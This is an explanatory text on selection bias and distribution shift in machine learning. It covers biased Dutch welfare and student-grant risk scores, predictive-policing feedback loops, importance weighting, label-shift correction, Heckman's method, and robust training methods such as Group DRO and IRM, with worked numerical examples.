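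Amsterdam's welfare checks were still biased after the city ended the project, because it went back to the caseworkers' process, which the city had found to be biased in its own test.

### Learned models and fixed rules

Rotterdam also used a machine-learning model to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The website *Rotterdam Risk Scores* says that the city used the model from 2017 to 2021 and that it appeared to discriminate by gender and language skill. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Journalists uncovered the apparent bias, whereas Amsterdam discovered its model's bias through its own tests.

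The Dutch student-grant checks produced a similar pattern without any machine learning. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 the agency DUO used a risk score to look for students who claimed it while living with their parents. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* describes fixed rules that gave each student 0 to 180 points, with more points for younger students and those living close to their parents. The rules also multiplied scores by 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education and by 0.8 for university students. Employees then used the scores and a further list of criteria to choose whom to visit at home.

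An outside study found that all three factors in the score were correlated with ethnic background, and that the system disproportionately rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk. Journalists had earlier asked 32 lawyers about their clients in these cases, and 367 of the 376 clients had a migration background. That figure covers only students who hired those lawyers, so it does not directly measure which students the agency selected. The government apologised in March 2024 and later announced that it would reverse the decisions based on the system and compensate the students.

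DUO's score had no training data, so biased data cannot have caused this discrimination. Its designers relied on "experiences" and "common sense", according to Amnesty International. But a model trained on the results of these home visits would inherit the bias in how the rules chose students. After the scandal became public, the minister ordered DUO to choose students at random instead. Random checks are fairer and also produce the kind of records that led to the right answer in the example of groups A and B.

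### Patrols that follow the records

A model's own decisions can also determine which data it learns from next. Predictive policing software, for example, uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols, and officers record more crime where they patrol.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this problem in 2016 by giving police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, to a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product. Lum summarises their article in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), from the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The Markup (2021) reports that the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates.

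The study was a simulation and did not use predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company replied that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a reasonable objection to applying the Oakland result to the product. Victims usually report a stolen car whether or not a patrol is nearby, so the feedback should be weaker for car theft. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the areas. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have been biased.

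*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the feedback mathematically. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B because they used to patrol A more. Each day, the software sends one patrol to A or B, with each district's probability equal to its share of the recorded crimes. In either district, the patrol has a 30% chance of finding a crime that day. Over 100 days, patrols find an average of 18 crimes in 60 days in A and 12 crimes in 40 days in B. This brings the average totals to 78 and 52, still a ratio of 60 to 40. The new data seem to confirm the old imbalance, and collecting more would not correct it.

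If patrols are even slightly more likely to find crime in A, A's share of the patrols tends to grow until it gets almost all of them. Ensign and colleagues represent this with an urn of coloured balls. The colour of each ball drawn decides which district the patrol visits, and each crime the patrol finds adds another ball of that colour.

Their remedy is to give less weight to each crime recorded in a district that patrols visit often. In the example, 18 crimes in 60 days of patrols and 12 in 40 both come to 0.3 a day, so the software would learn that the two districts have the same crime rate. This works only if the police keep sending some patrols to every district.

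### Predictions that change the outcome

The patrols in this example change the records but not the amount of crime. Other predictions change the outcome itself. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient is at high risk may start treatment early and prevent the illness. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for such cases in 2020. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) restates their main results.

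Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people react to the model. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the distribution that θ* itself produces:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(X, Y, θ) over D(θ*).

An operator who retrains a stable model on new data will get the same model back.

For a small example, suppose a city forecasts that θ% of benefit applications will contain errors and announces a matching number of checks. Applicants respond by taking more care, so the actual error rate is 12 − 0.5θ. Each year, the city uses the previous year's rate as its new forecast:

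| Year | Forecast | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12% |
| 2 | 12% | 6% |
| 3 | 6% | 9% |
| 4 | 9% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 8.25% |

The forecasts approach the stable point of 8%, where the forecast matches the rate it produces, because 12 − 0.5 × 8 = 8. If applicants reacted more strongly and the rate were 20 − 1.5θ, the stable point would still be 8%, but repeated retraining would move the forecasts away from it. Starting from a forecast of 9%, the rate would be 6.5%, then 10.25%, then about 4.6%.

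Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for retraining to reach a stable point. It does so if

εβ/γ < 1,

where ε measures how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model, β how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. For squared error in the example above, β and γ are equal, so the ratio is simply 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

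A stable model has the lowest loss on the population it has produced, but a different model might have produced a population on which its own loss was lower. The condition also assumes that the operator sees every outcome, which selective labels prevent.

Valdrighi and colleagues show how badly retraining can then go wrong. In their example, which can be read as a lender's decision, every applicant would repay. A feature x equals −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the rest. The lender gives each applicant a score of θx, where θ is between 0 and some maximum B, and approves anyone who scores at least 0. With repayment data on everyone, training would set θ to 0 and the lender would approve all the applicants. But if θ starts above 0, the lender approves only the people with x equal to 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to B. The lender keeps refusing the other 90%, and its records contain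 no evidence that they would have repaid.

Their method uses the features of rejected applicants and sets upper and lower limits on how likely each was to repay. It then chooses the model with the lowest loss in roughly the worst case within those limits. They prove that each retraining gives a result within a bounded distance of the one it would give with complete data. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as one with access to every outcome. The bound depends on what the lender knows about the people it refused. If their repayment probabilities could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the guarantee is weak, and the lender may have to approve some of these applicants to learn whether they repay.

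## Can reweighting the data undo the way they were selected?

The lender in the last example had no repayment records for 90% of its applicants, and no calculation could replace them. Often, though, the training data contain every kind of case but in the wrong proportions. A developer can then use importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by its kind's share of the target population divided by that kind's share of the training data.

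The justification takes three lines. For a model f, with sums over every possible pair of input and label,

risk in use = Σ P_use(x,y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ P_train(x,y) × [P_use(x,y) / P_train(x,y)] × ℓ(f(x), y)

= the expected value of w × ℓ(f(X), Y) over the training distribution,

where the weight w is the ratio in square brackets. Under covariate shift P(Y|X) cancels, which leaves w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x). Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed these weights in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, expressed them through the selection variable S. If selection depends only on the input, the weight is P(S=1) / P(S=1|x), so an example with a quarter of the average chance of entering the data gets a weight of 4.

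For the pedestrian detector, the weights are

| | Share of the company's images | Share on the road | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Night | 10% | 40% | 4 |

If the company applies these weights to its test results, it gets a miss rate of 0.9 × 0.67 × 5% + 0.1 × 4 × 20% = 11%, which is the true rate on the road. It can also use the weights in training, where a pedestrian missed at night then counts six times as much as one missed by day.

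Weighted training mainly helps a model that cannot fit every group at once. The clinic's blood test needed a threshold of 50 for group A and 40 for group B. If the clinic moves to a town with 100 patients from A and 900 from B, the weights are 1/9 for A and 9 for B, and training lowers the single threshold from 50 to 40. The model then makes 20 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 180, but all 20 are in group A. A model with a separate threshold for each group would not need the weights.

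Shimodaira proved that, for large samples, the ratio above is the best weight when no setting of the model can express the true relation between input and label. If the model can express that relation, unweighted training also finds it, with less random error. Zadrozny's experiment on American census records is consistent with this. Zadrozny made people under 30 nine times as likely as others to enter the training data and applied no weights. As the training set grew, the biased selection did less harm to logistic regression, but the error rate rose for naive Bayes, a simpler method that wrongly treats the inputs as unrelated within each class.

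(Amsterdam's weights for its welfare model had a different purpose, which was to equalise wrongful flags between groups.)

### The cost of uneven weights

A weight of 4 doesn't turn one night image into four different ones. Statisticians measure the loss of information by the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For 1,000 of the company's images, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × 0.67² + 100 × 4²) = 500. The weighted average loss is then about as precise as a plain average over 500 images with the same mix of day and night as the road, if the loss varies about as much by day as by night. If only 10 of the 1,000 images were taken at night, each would need a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would be 61.

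Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved a guarantee of the same form. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, the risk exceeds the weighted average loss on n examples by at most

2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 E[w²] log(1/δ) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where M is the largest possible weight and E[w²] is the average squared weight. In the detector example E[w²] is 2, so the second term is as large as it would be with half as many unweighted examples.

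With continuous inputs, the weights may have no upper limit. Cortes and colleagues give the example of training inputs that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while the inputs after deployment follow one with the same average and a standard deviation of 10. The few training examples far from the centre then receive such large weights that they practically determine the model. In an experiment with two-dimensional data, a weighted model still had an error rate near 50% after 5,000 examples when the training inputs were 0.3 times as spread out as the inputs after deployment. It learned quickly when they were 0.75 times as spread out. For bell curves, the variance of the weights becomes infinite once this ratio falls to about 0.71.

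Practitioners often cap the largest weights. In the same experiment, capping made no difference until it reached the top 1% of weights, and then it made the model worse. Replacing each weight with the average of similar-sized weights worked better. Kanamori and Shimodaira, in a chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, warn that full weighting removes bias in large samples but tends to add variance in small ones. They derive a criterion for choosing a compromise.

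### When the weights are wrong

Weights based on the inputs are correct only if selection depends on those inputs alone. The electricity company inspected 10% of customers in district A and 13.5% in district B. Weighting by district gives each district its proper share of the data, but the recorded theft rate in B stays at 30%, because tip-offs had led the company to the thieves. Across both districts, the estimated theft rate falls only from 21% to 20%, but the true rate is 7.5%. Zadrozny therefore advises that the inputs include every variable that affects selection, even if it has no direct effect on the outcome.

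Recording the tip-offs reveals that the company never inspected customers in district B without one, so calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. The same problem arises when a detector is trained without images of snow. Suppose that 55% of road images show a clear day, 35% a clear night and 10% snow, and that the detector misses half of all pedestrians in snow. The true miss rate is 14.8%, but a weighted test on clear images gives 10.8%. Correct weights would average 0.9 here instead of 1, which could alert developers to the missing images, but not if they rescale the weights to average 1.

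A developer also needs an unlabeled sample of the target population. A common way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell training images from road images, using equal numbers of each. An ideal classifier would give a night image an 80% probability of coming from the road, which yields the correct weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. But the road sample must be representative. If the company collected it in June, when only 20% of driving was at night, the weights would be 0.89 for day images and 2 for night images, and the weighted test would give an estimated miss rate of 8% instead of 11%.

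Such a classifier may also pick up differences unrelated to pedestrians, such as the colour tint of a new camera. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, point out that weighting for irrelevant differences adds variance without correcting anything. Their method first uses the labelled data to learn a short list of numbers that summarises what each input reveals about its label. It then uses those numbers to estimate the weights and train the final model.

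In theory, using the summary can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Without it, the researchers' upper bound on the avoidable part of the risk shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+p)), where n is the amount of data, p is the number of inputs and β measures how smooth the true relation is. Their method replaces p with d, the length of the summary. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data when d is 5, but 2⁵² times as much when p is 100. This result assumes that the summary keeps everything relevant to the label, which is hard to guarantee because the method learns the summary from the biased data. In experiments on six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants the researchers compared.

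Before a model is launched, there may be no sample of the target data. A hospital could still estimate how its model would perform if doctors ordered a laboratory test for more patients, by weighting its existing records to imitate that policy. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, warn that these estimates can vary wildly when the weights are large. For small changes, the paper approximates the new loss with a formula that doesn't use weights, and in a test on images this estimated accuracy much more reliably than weighting did.

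### Estimating a change in the labels

The hospital that trained a pneumonia detector in August faces label shift in January. To correct for this, it needs a weight for each label, but nobody has diagnosed the new patients yet. Lipton and colleagues estimate the weights from the detector's output.

Suppose that on held-back August records the detector flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. Under label shift, these rates still hold in January. If a share q of January's patients have pneumonia, the detector will flag a share 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q). If it flags 13.5% of them, then

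q = (0.135 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 5%.

Pneumonia had a frequency of 0.1% in the training data, so its weight is 5/0.1 = 50, and the weight for everyone else is 95/99.9 = 0.95. With more than two labels, the same calculation is

w = C⁻¹μ,

where C is the confusion matrix, which records how often each output occurred together with each true label in the old data, and μ lists how often each output occurs now.

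The hospital could retrain the model with these weights, but if the model outputs probabilities, the hospital can skip retraining and multiply the predicted odds of pneumonia by 50/0.95, or about 53. A coughing patient's predicted risk then rises from 0.8% to 30%, the correct figure in the original example. The same method would help the bank that kept only one honest payment in ten, if it had forgotten to correct for that factor of 10.

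The detector doesn't have to be accurate, but it must flag sick patients and the others at different rates, because the formula divides by the difference between those rates. A small difference magnifies random error. With 1,000 new patients, the share flagged is typically off by 1.1 percentage points, so the estimate of q is off by 1.1/0.7, or about 1.5 points. If the detector flagged 12% of sick patients and 10% of the others, a 1-point error in the share flagged would become a 50-point error in q. The training data must also contain every label that occurs in use.

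The assumption of label shift is the weakest part. Suppose pneumonia stays at 0.1%, but a harmless virus makes more people cough and raises the detector's false positive rate from 10% to 13.4%. The detector again flags 13.5% of patients, so the hospital concludes that 5% have pneumonia. The hospital cannot tell from the share of patients flagged whether there is an outbreak or a new source of false alarms, and the same was true of alert counts for Epic's sepsis model.

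Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, compared this method with an older one that looks for the label frequencies that make the new patients' predicted probabilities most likely. The older method's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. They attribute this to information lost in the confusion matrix, which can treat a patient with a predicted risk of 51% the same as one with 99%. But the older method can fail unless the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% are ill. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so developers should first adjust their probabilities on held-back data.

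### Heckman's two steps

Neither kind of weight helps when selection depends on factors that nobody recorded and that also affect the outcome. James Heckman's correction was designed for this case. In his wage equation, the troublesome term was E(U₁ | U₂ > −X₂β₂), the average of the unmeasured influences on wages among women who chose to work. If U₁ and U₂ jointly follow a bell curve and U₂ has a standard deviation of 1, this term equals

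c × φ(z) / Φ(z), with z = X₂β₂.

Here c is the covariance of U₁ and U₂, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which is the probability that the woman works. Economists write the ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) as λ. It is 0.80 for a woman with a 50% chance of working, 0.29 at 84% and 0.06 at 98%, so the distortion shrinks as selection becomes less severe.

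An economist first uses data on all women, with and without jobs, to estimate each woman's probability of working, and calculates λ from that probability. The economist then regresses wages among the working women, including λ as an additional variable, and the coefficient on λ estimates c.

The method works best with a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Suppose mothers in two towns receive the same job offers, averaging $20 an hour, and c is $5. In the town without a public nursery, half of them work, so λ is 0.798 and their recorded wages average 20 + 5 × 0.798 = $23.99. In the town with a nursery, 84% work, so λ is 0.288 and the average is 20 + 5 × 0.288 = $21.44. An economist who knows only the recorded wages and the shares who work can divide the difference in average wages, $2.55, by the difference in λ, 0.51, to get c = $5. Subtracting c × λ from each town's average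 then gives the true average offer of $20.

This calculation depends on the nursery having no effect on the offers. If towns with nurseries also have better-paid jobs, the answer will be wrong, and the economist will not be able to detect the mistake from the recorded wages. Without a variable like the nursery, the economist has to rely on the exact shape of λ, and therefore on the assumption of a bell curve, to separate the effect of selection from the effects of the other variables. The electricity company might be able to use a customer's distance from the inspectors' depot, if it affects inspections but not theft. The contraction method of Lakkaraju and colleagues uses a similar source of variation, because the judge a defendant happens to get affects release but not the defendant's character.

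Zadrozny notes that Heckman's procedure applies only to linear regression. A developer can't add λ to an image classifier and expect the same result.

### Weights that wear off

Importance weighting can also lose its effect as a neural network trains for longer. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had largely disappeared. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test pictures on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random seed.

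The explanation is that a large network can classify every training example correctly, so it has no errors to trade against each other. Suppose all dogs lie at +1 on a line and all cats at −1, and the network's score for dog is s(x − b), where b is the boundary and s is the steepness. When scores are confident, the usual loss is close to e^(−s(1−b)) for a dog and e^(−s(1+b)) for a cat. If dogs have weight w, the total loss is lowest at

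b = −ln(w) / (2s).

With a weight of 256, the boundary moves 0.28 towards the cats when s is 10, but only 0.003 when s is 1,000. Training can always reduce the loss further by increasing s, so the boundary drifts back to the midpoint. Byrd and Lipton based their hypothesis on earlier proofs of this behaviour for linear networks.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, keeps s small and preserved some of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit s and did not help. But with L2 regularisation, the strength of the correction depends on the size of the penalty as well as on the weights, and Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to choose that size. Stopping early has the same drawback, because the strength of the correction then depends on when training stops. When they trained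 a language model to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes over the data to settle. Developers usually make three or four, so weights can matter in ordinary use.

Later work has mostly explained the finding instead of overturning it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analysed mathematically how weights affect the course of training and performance on new data. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that weighting had an effect early in training that later faded, and that L2 regularisation partly restored it. In its test of covariate shift, weighting made little difference, perhaps because the data were unsuitable. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods in which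 a network learns the importance weights during training.

Several remedies avoid the problem:

- Discarding examples changed the networks' predictions in Byrd and Lipton's experiments where weighting did not, which matches what Sagawa and colleagues found for waterbirds. It is wasteful, however. To reach the road's mix from 1,000 images, the detector company would have to keep 100 night images and only 150 of its 900 day images, half the effective sample size under weighting.
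- Under label shift, a developer can leave the network as it is and adjust the odds afterwards, as in the pneumonia example.
- Jiao and colleagues describe dynamic importance weighting, a 2020 method that keeps re-estimating the weights as the network's internal representation changes. Their own final model uses only a short summary of each input, which may make it less able to fit every training example and so leave the weights more influence.

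Liu and colleagues describe other methods that give more weight to examples an earlier model got wrong, without trying to match a particular target population. These methods are related to the worst-group training in the next section.

### Where no method can succeed

Even with a perfect training procedure, unlabelled data from the target population may not be enough. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labelled training examples and unlabelled target examples. They considered three assumptions:

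- Covariate shift holds, so P(Y|X) is the same in both populations.
- The inputs are similar, in the sense that any region where two candidate rules disagree has nearly the same probability in both populations.
- A single candidate rule has a low error rate in both populations.

Earlier work had shown that even ordinary training is guaranteed to succeed if the inputs in training and deployment are similar and a single rule works well on both. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift combined with only one of these two conditions does not guarantee success. However large the samples, every method has some case in which its error rate is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

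One of their constructions can be read as a lending problem. A lender predicts that applicants will repay if their debt, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below some cut-off. Its past borrowers' debts are spread evenly over the scale. Those below 0.7 repaid, those between 0.7 and 0.9 defaulted, and those above 0.9 repaid, perhaps because they had other wealth. Ordinary training sets the cut-off at 0.7, which misclassifies 10% of past borrowers. Suppose the lender then enters a market where everyone's debt is above 0.9. Weighted training counts only the past borrowers in that range, so it raises the cut-off to 1 and approves every applicant there.

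Weighting gives the right prediction for every new applicant if they all repay and the wrong one if they all default, while ordinary training does the opposite. The lender's data are identical in both cases, so no method can identify the right cut-off from them.

The second case seems to violate covariate shift, since past borrowers with debts above 0.9 repaid and new applicants with debts above 0.9 default. The researchers avoid this by interleaving the two groups, so that past borrowers have debts such as 0.9001 and 0.9003 and new applicants have debts such as 0.9002 and 0.9004. No debt level then occurs in both groups, so there is no shared level at which P(Y|X) differs.

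This doesn't contradict the three-line derivation, which requires every kind of target case to appear in training. The researchers add that giving the missing debt levels a tiny probability in training would meet that requirement but make no practical difference, because the lender would need an enormous sample to see any of them. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, later showed that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of these can be unlabelled examples from the target population, which are often much easier to get.

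The theorems concern the worst case. A real lender would also assume that people with debts of 0.9001 and 0.9002 behave alike, and would usually be right. Neither the old labels nor the new applicants' debts can confirm this assumption, but the lender can test it by making a few loans in the new market. In this example, the first repayment or default would show which cut-off is correct.

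## Do robust training methods work on real shifts?

Importance weighting needs a sample of the target population. A company about to sell its detector in a country where it has never filmed has no such sample. Researchers have developed robust training methods to prepare a model for populations nobody has sampled yet. These methods fall into four main families, each based on a different assumption about what can change.

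### Training for the worst group

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, replaces the average training loss with the worst average loss over a set Q of distributions that the developer considers possible:

min over f of [ max over q in Q of E_q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] ].

Much depends on the choice of Q. If it contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, the model may sacrifice accuracy to guard against populations that would never occur. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* therefore uses a narrower set. In its version, Group DRO, the developer sorts the training examples into groups, and Q contains every possible mixture of those groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst group. The objective simplifies to

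min over f of [ max over groups g of E_g[ℓ(f(X), Y)] ].

The clinic's blood test shows the difference. The data included 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, and the model could adjust only one threshold.

| Threshold | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 0% | 18% | 20% |
| 45 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 0% | 20% | 2% | 20% |

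Ordinary training sets the threshold at 50, and Group DRO sets it at 45. At 45, the error rate is 10% whatever mix of A and B comes to the clinic. At 50, it would be 18% in a town where B made up 90% of the patients. But in the original town, Group DRO causes 80 more errors per 1,000 patients than ordinary training, with 90 more in A and 10 fewer in B. Group DRO also provides no guarantee for a group C absent from the training data.

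In practice, the training algorithm keeps raising the weight of whichever groups have a high loss. It is therefore a form of importance weighting, and it too loses its effect once a large network fits every training example. The remedy is also similar. These are the accuracies on the worst group of test cases, in per cent:

| | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
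| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 41.1 | 41.1 | 88.3 |
| Whether two sentences contradict each other | 65.7 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

In the second task, the rare group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. Ordinary training stopped early scored only 6.7%, 25.0% and 66.0% on the worst groups, so stopping early was not enough by itself. The average accuracy of the best version of Group DRO was 1 to 4 points lower than that of ordinary training run to the end.

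These are large gains, but they depend on having group labels for every training example and knowing which groups matter. Without group labels, a developer can give extra weight to the examples that an earlier model got wrong, as in Just Train Twice, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues describe. Some of those examples may count as errors only because an annotator mislabelled them, and the extra weight then makes the new model more likely to learn the wrong labels.

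### Looking for what stays the same

Group DRO can't remove a spurious correlation that is useful in every group. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for this problem, using the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. If 80% of cows and 20% of camels stand on grass in photographs from one country, and 90% and 10% do in photographs from another, then an animal on grass has an 80% chance of being a cow in the first country and a 90% chance in the second, assuming cows and camels are equally common. A cow-shaped animal is a cow in both countries. The link between grass and cows varies in strength, which suggests that it could fail altogether somewhere else.

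Ordinary training pools the photographs and loses this information. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, keeps the countries apart as separate environments and looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in all of them. Its practical version minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e as f's output is scaled up or down)² ],

where R_e is the loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero if making the model more or less confident would not reduce its loss in that environment. A model that relied on grass should be more confident in the second country than in the first, so no single scale would suit both and it would pay a penalty.

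"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method, IRM, on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so a model that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour was a better clue in training, where it matched the label in 80% of the pictures in one environment and 90% in the other, but it matched in only 10% of the test pictures. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM gave 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, where a network trained on grey digits did slightly better, at 73.0%.

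IRM assumes that some set of features has the same relation to the label everywhere, and that the training environments differ enough to expose all the other features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that the second condition is demanding. In their linear model, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise it relies on spurious features, and a predictor that uses only spurious features can even have a lower training loss than the best invariant one. The coloured digits had two environments and one spurious feature. If photographs of animals had ten spurious features, such as the ground, the sky, fences and shadows, a developer would need at least 11 environments.

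The result for non-linear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that almost minimises the IRM objective and looks invariant on the training data, yet makes nearly the same predictions as ordinary training in environments that differ enough from the training ones. If the spurious correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. The proofs assume unlimited data from each training environment, so the failure is not due to a shortage of examples. They also apply to several later variants of IRM.

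### Making domains look alike

Another family of methods tries to make the data from different places, or domains, indistinguishable inside the network. If Φ(X) is the list of numbers that the network computes from an input, the developer minimises

average loss on labelled data + λ × distance between the distributions of Φ(X) in the different domains.

A method called CORAL measures the distance by comparing the averages and covariances of these numbers. Domain-adversarial training trains a second network to predict the domain from Φ(X), while training the first network to make that impossible. If the developer has unlabelled data from the target population, that population can be one of the domains.

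Feature alignment assumes that the features that matter are equally common everywhere, which label shift violates. In the hospital example, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia in August and 5% in January. If alignment succeeds perfectly, the model produces each output as often in January as in August. A model that correctly flagged 0.1% of patients in August would also flag 0.1% in January and miss at least 98% of the people with pneumonia. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly object that even a true cause of the label can have a different distribution in each environment, in which case alignment would discard it.

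### Adapting to the new data

A developer can also adjust the model once new data arrives. In self-training, the model labels new examples, and the developer retrains it on those it labeled most confidently. Test-time adaptation updates the model while it is in use, sometimes changing only a small part of the network.

Training a model on its own confident predictions, without any correct labels from the new setting, works only if most of those predictions are right to begin with. If a detector misses people in dark clothes at night and gives those predictions high confidence, it will label the pictures "no pedestrian" and then train on those wrong labels. Developers can reduce this risk by having people label a few of the new examples.

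### The large comparisons

By 2020 there were dozens of robust methods, but researchers had tested them on different data with different networks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training under equal conditions, using seven image collections that each had several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each network was trained on all of a collection's domains but one, then tested on the remaining one. The study ran the whole comparison three times and trained 45,900 networks in total.

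Every method has settings that someone has to choose, such as the strength of a penalty. The fair way is to choose them using only the training domains. The researchers also tried choosing them on the test domain, which a real user could not do without labelled data from it. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were

| | Seven collections, settings chosen fairly | Coloured digits, settings chosen fairly | Coloured digits, settings chosen on the test domain |
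|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. IRM did far better on the coloured digits, the task its inventors had designed, but only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test domain.

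Ordinary training with a fairly large network and varied, randomly altered training pictures also beat the best published results on four of the collections. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from comparing new methods with weak baselines. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not rule out that the other methods could do better. They noted that choosing settings on the test domain raised accuracy by about 2 points, which suggests some room for improvement.

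Benchmarks made of cartoons and coloured digits are a poor guide to how methods will perform in hospitals. The WILDS collection from Koh and colleagues is a better one, with tasks such as recognising tumours in slides from a new hospital or animals in pictures from a new camera. On all ten of its datasets, models trained with existing methods did worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets and tested alignment, self-training and pre-training methods that use them. Many of these methods did no better than ordinary training on the labelled data alone, and the only clear improvements were on the tumour slides and a set of satellite images. The methods that worked there relied on altering pictures, for example by changing their colours,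 and nobody had equally good ways to alter text or molecules.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks that use tables of data, such as medical records and loan files. The best ordinary models lost between 1 and 34 percentage points of accuracy under the shifts. The largest loss was in predicting pupils' answers at unfamiliar schools, while a diabetes model lost 4.5 points under a shift in patients' race. No method consistently beat boosted trees, a standard technique that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Some robust methods had a smaller accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar data, but mainly because they did worse on the familiar data.

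The size of these gaps is weak evidence of how harmful shifts usually are, because both collections include only shifts that reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues also examined several shifts that did not reduce it, including a change of location for object recognition in BDD100K, the American driving images. That is mildly reassuring for self-driving cars, though all of BDD100K's locations are in the United States.

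### Why plain training is hard to beat

One explanation is that a robustness penalty raises the error in the training domains, which adds to the error in every other domain. The error in a new domain is the error in the training domains plus the gap between the two. Suppose ordinary training gives a 10% error rate in the training domains and a gap of 12 points, for 22% in the new domain. A penalty that cuts the gap to 8 points but raises the training error to 15% gives 23%. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes that many methods fail in this way, and suggests minimising the penalty only among models that already have the lowest possible training loss. The tabular results fit this explanation well.

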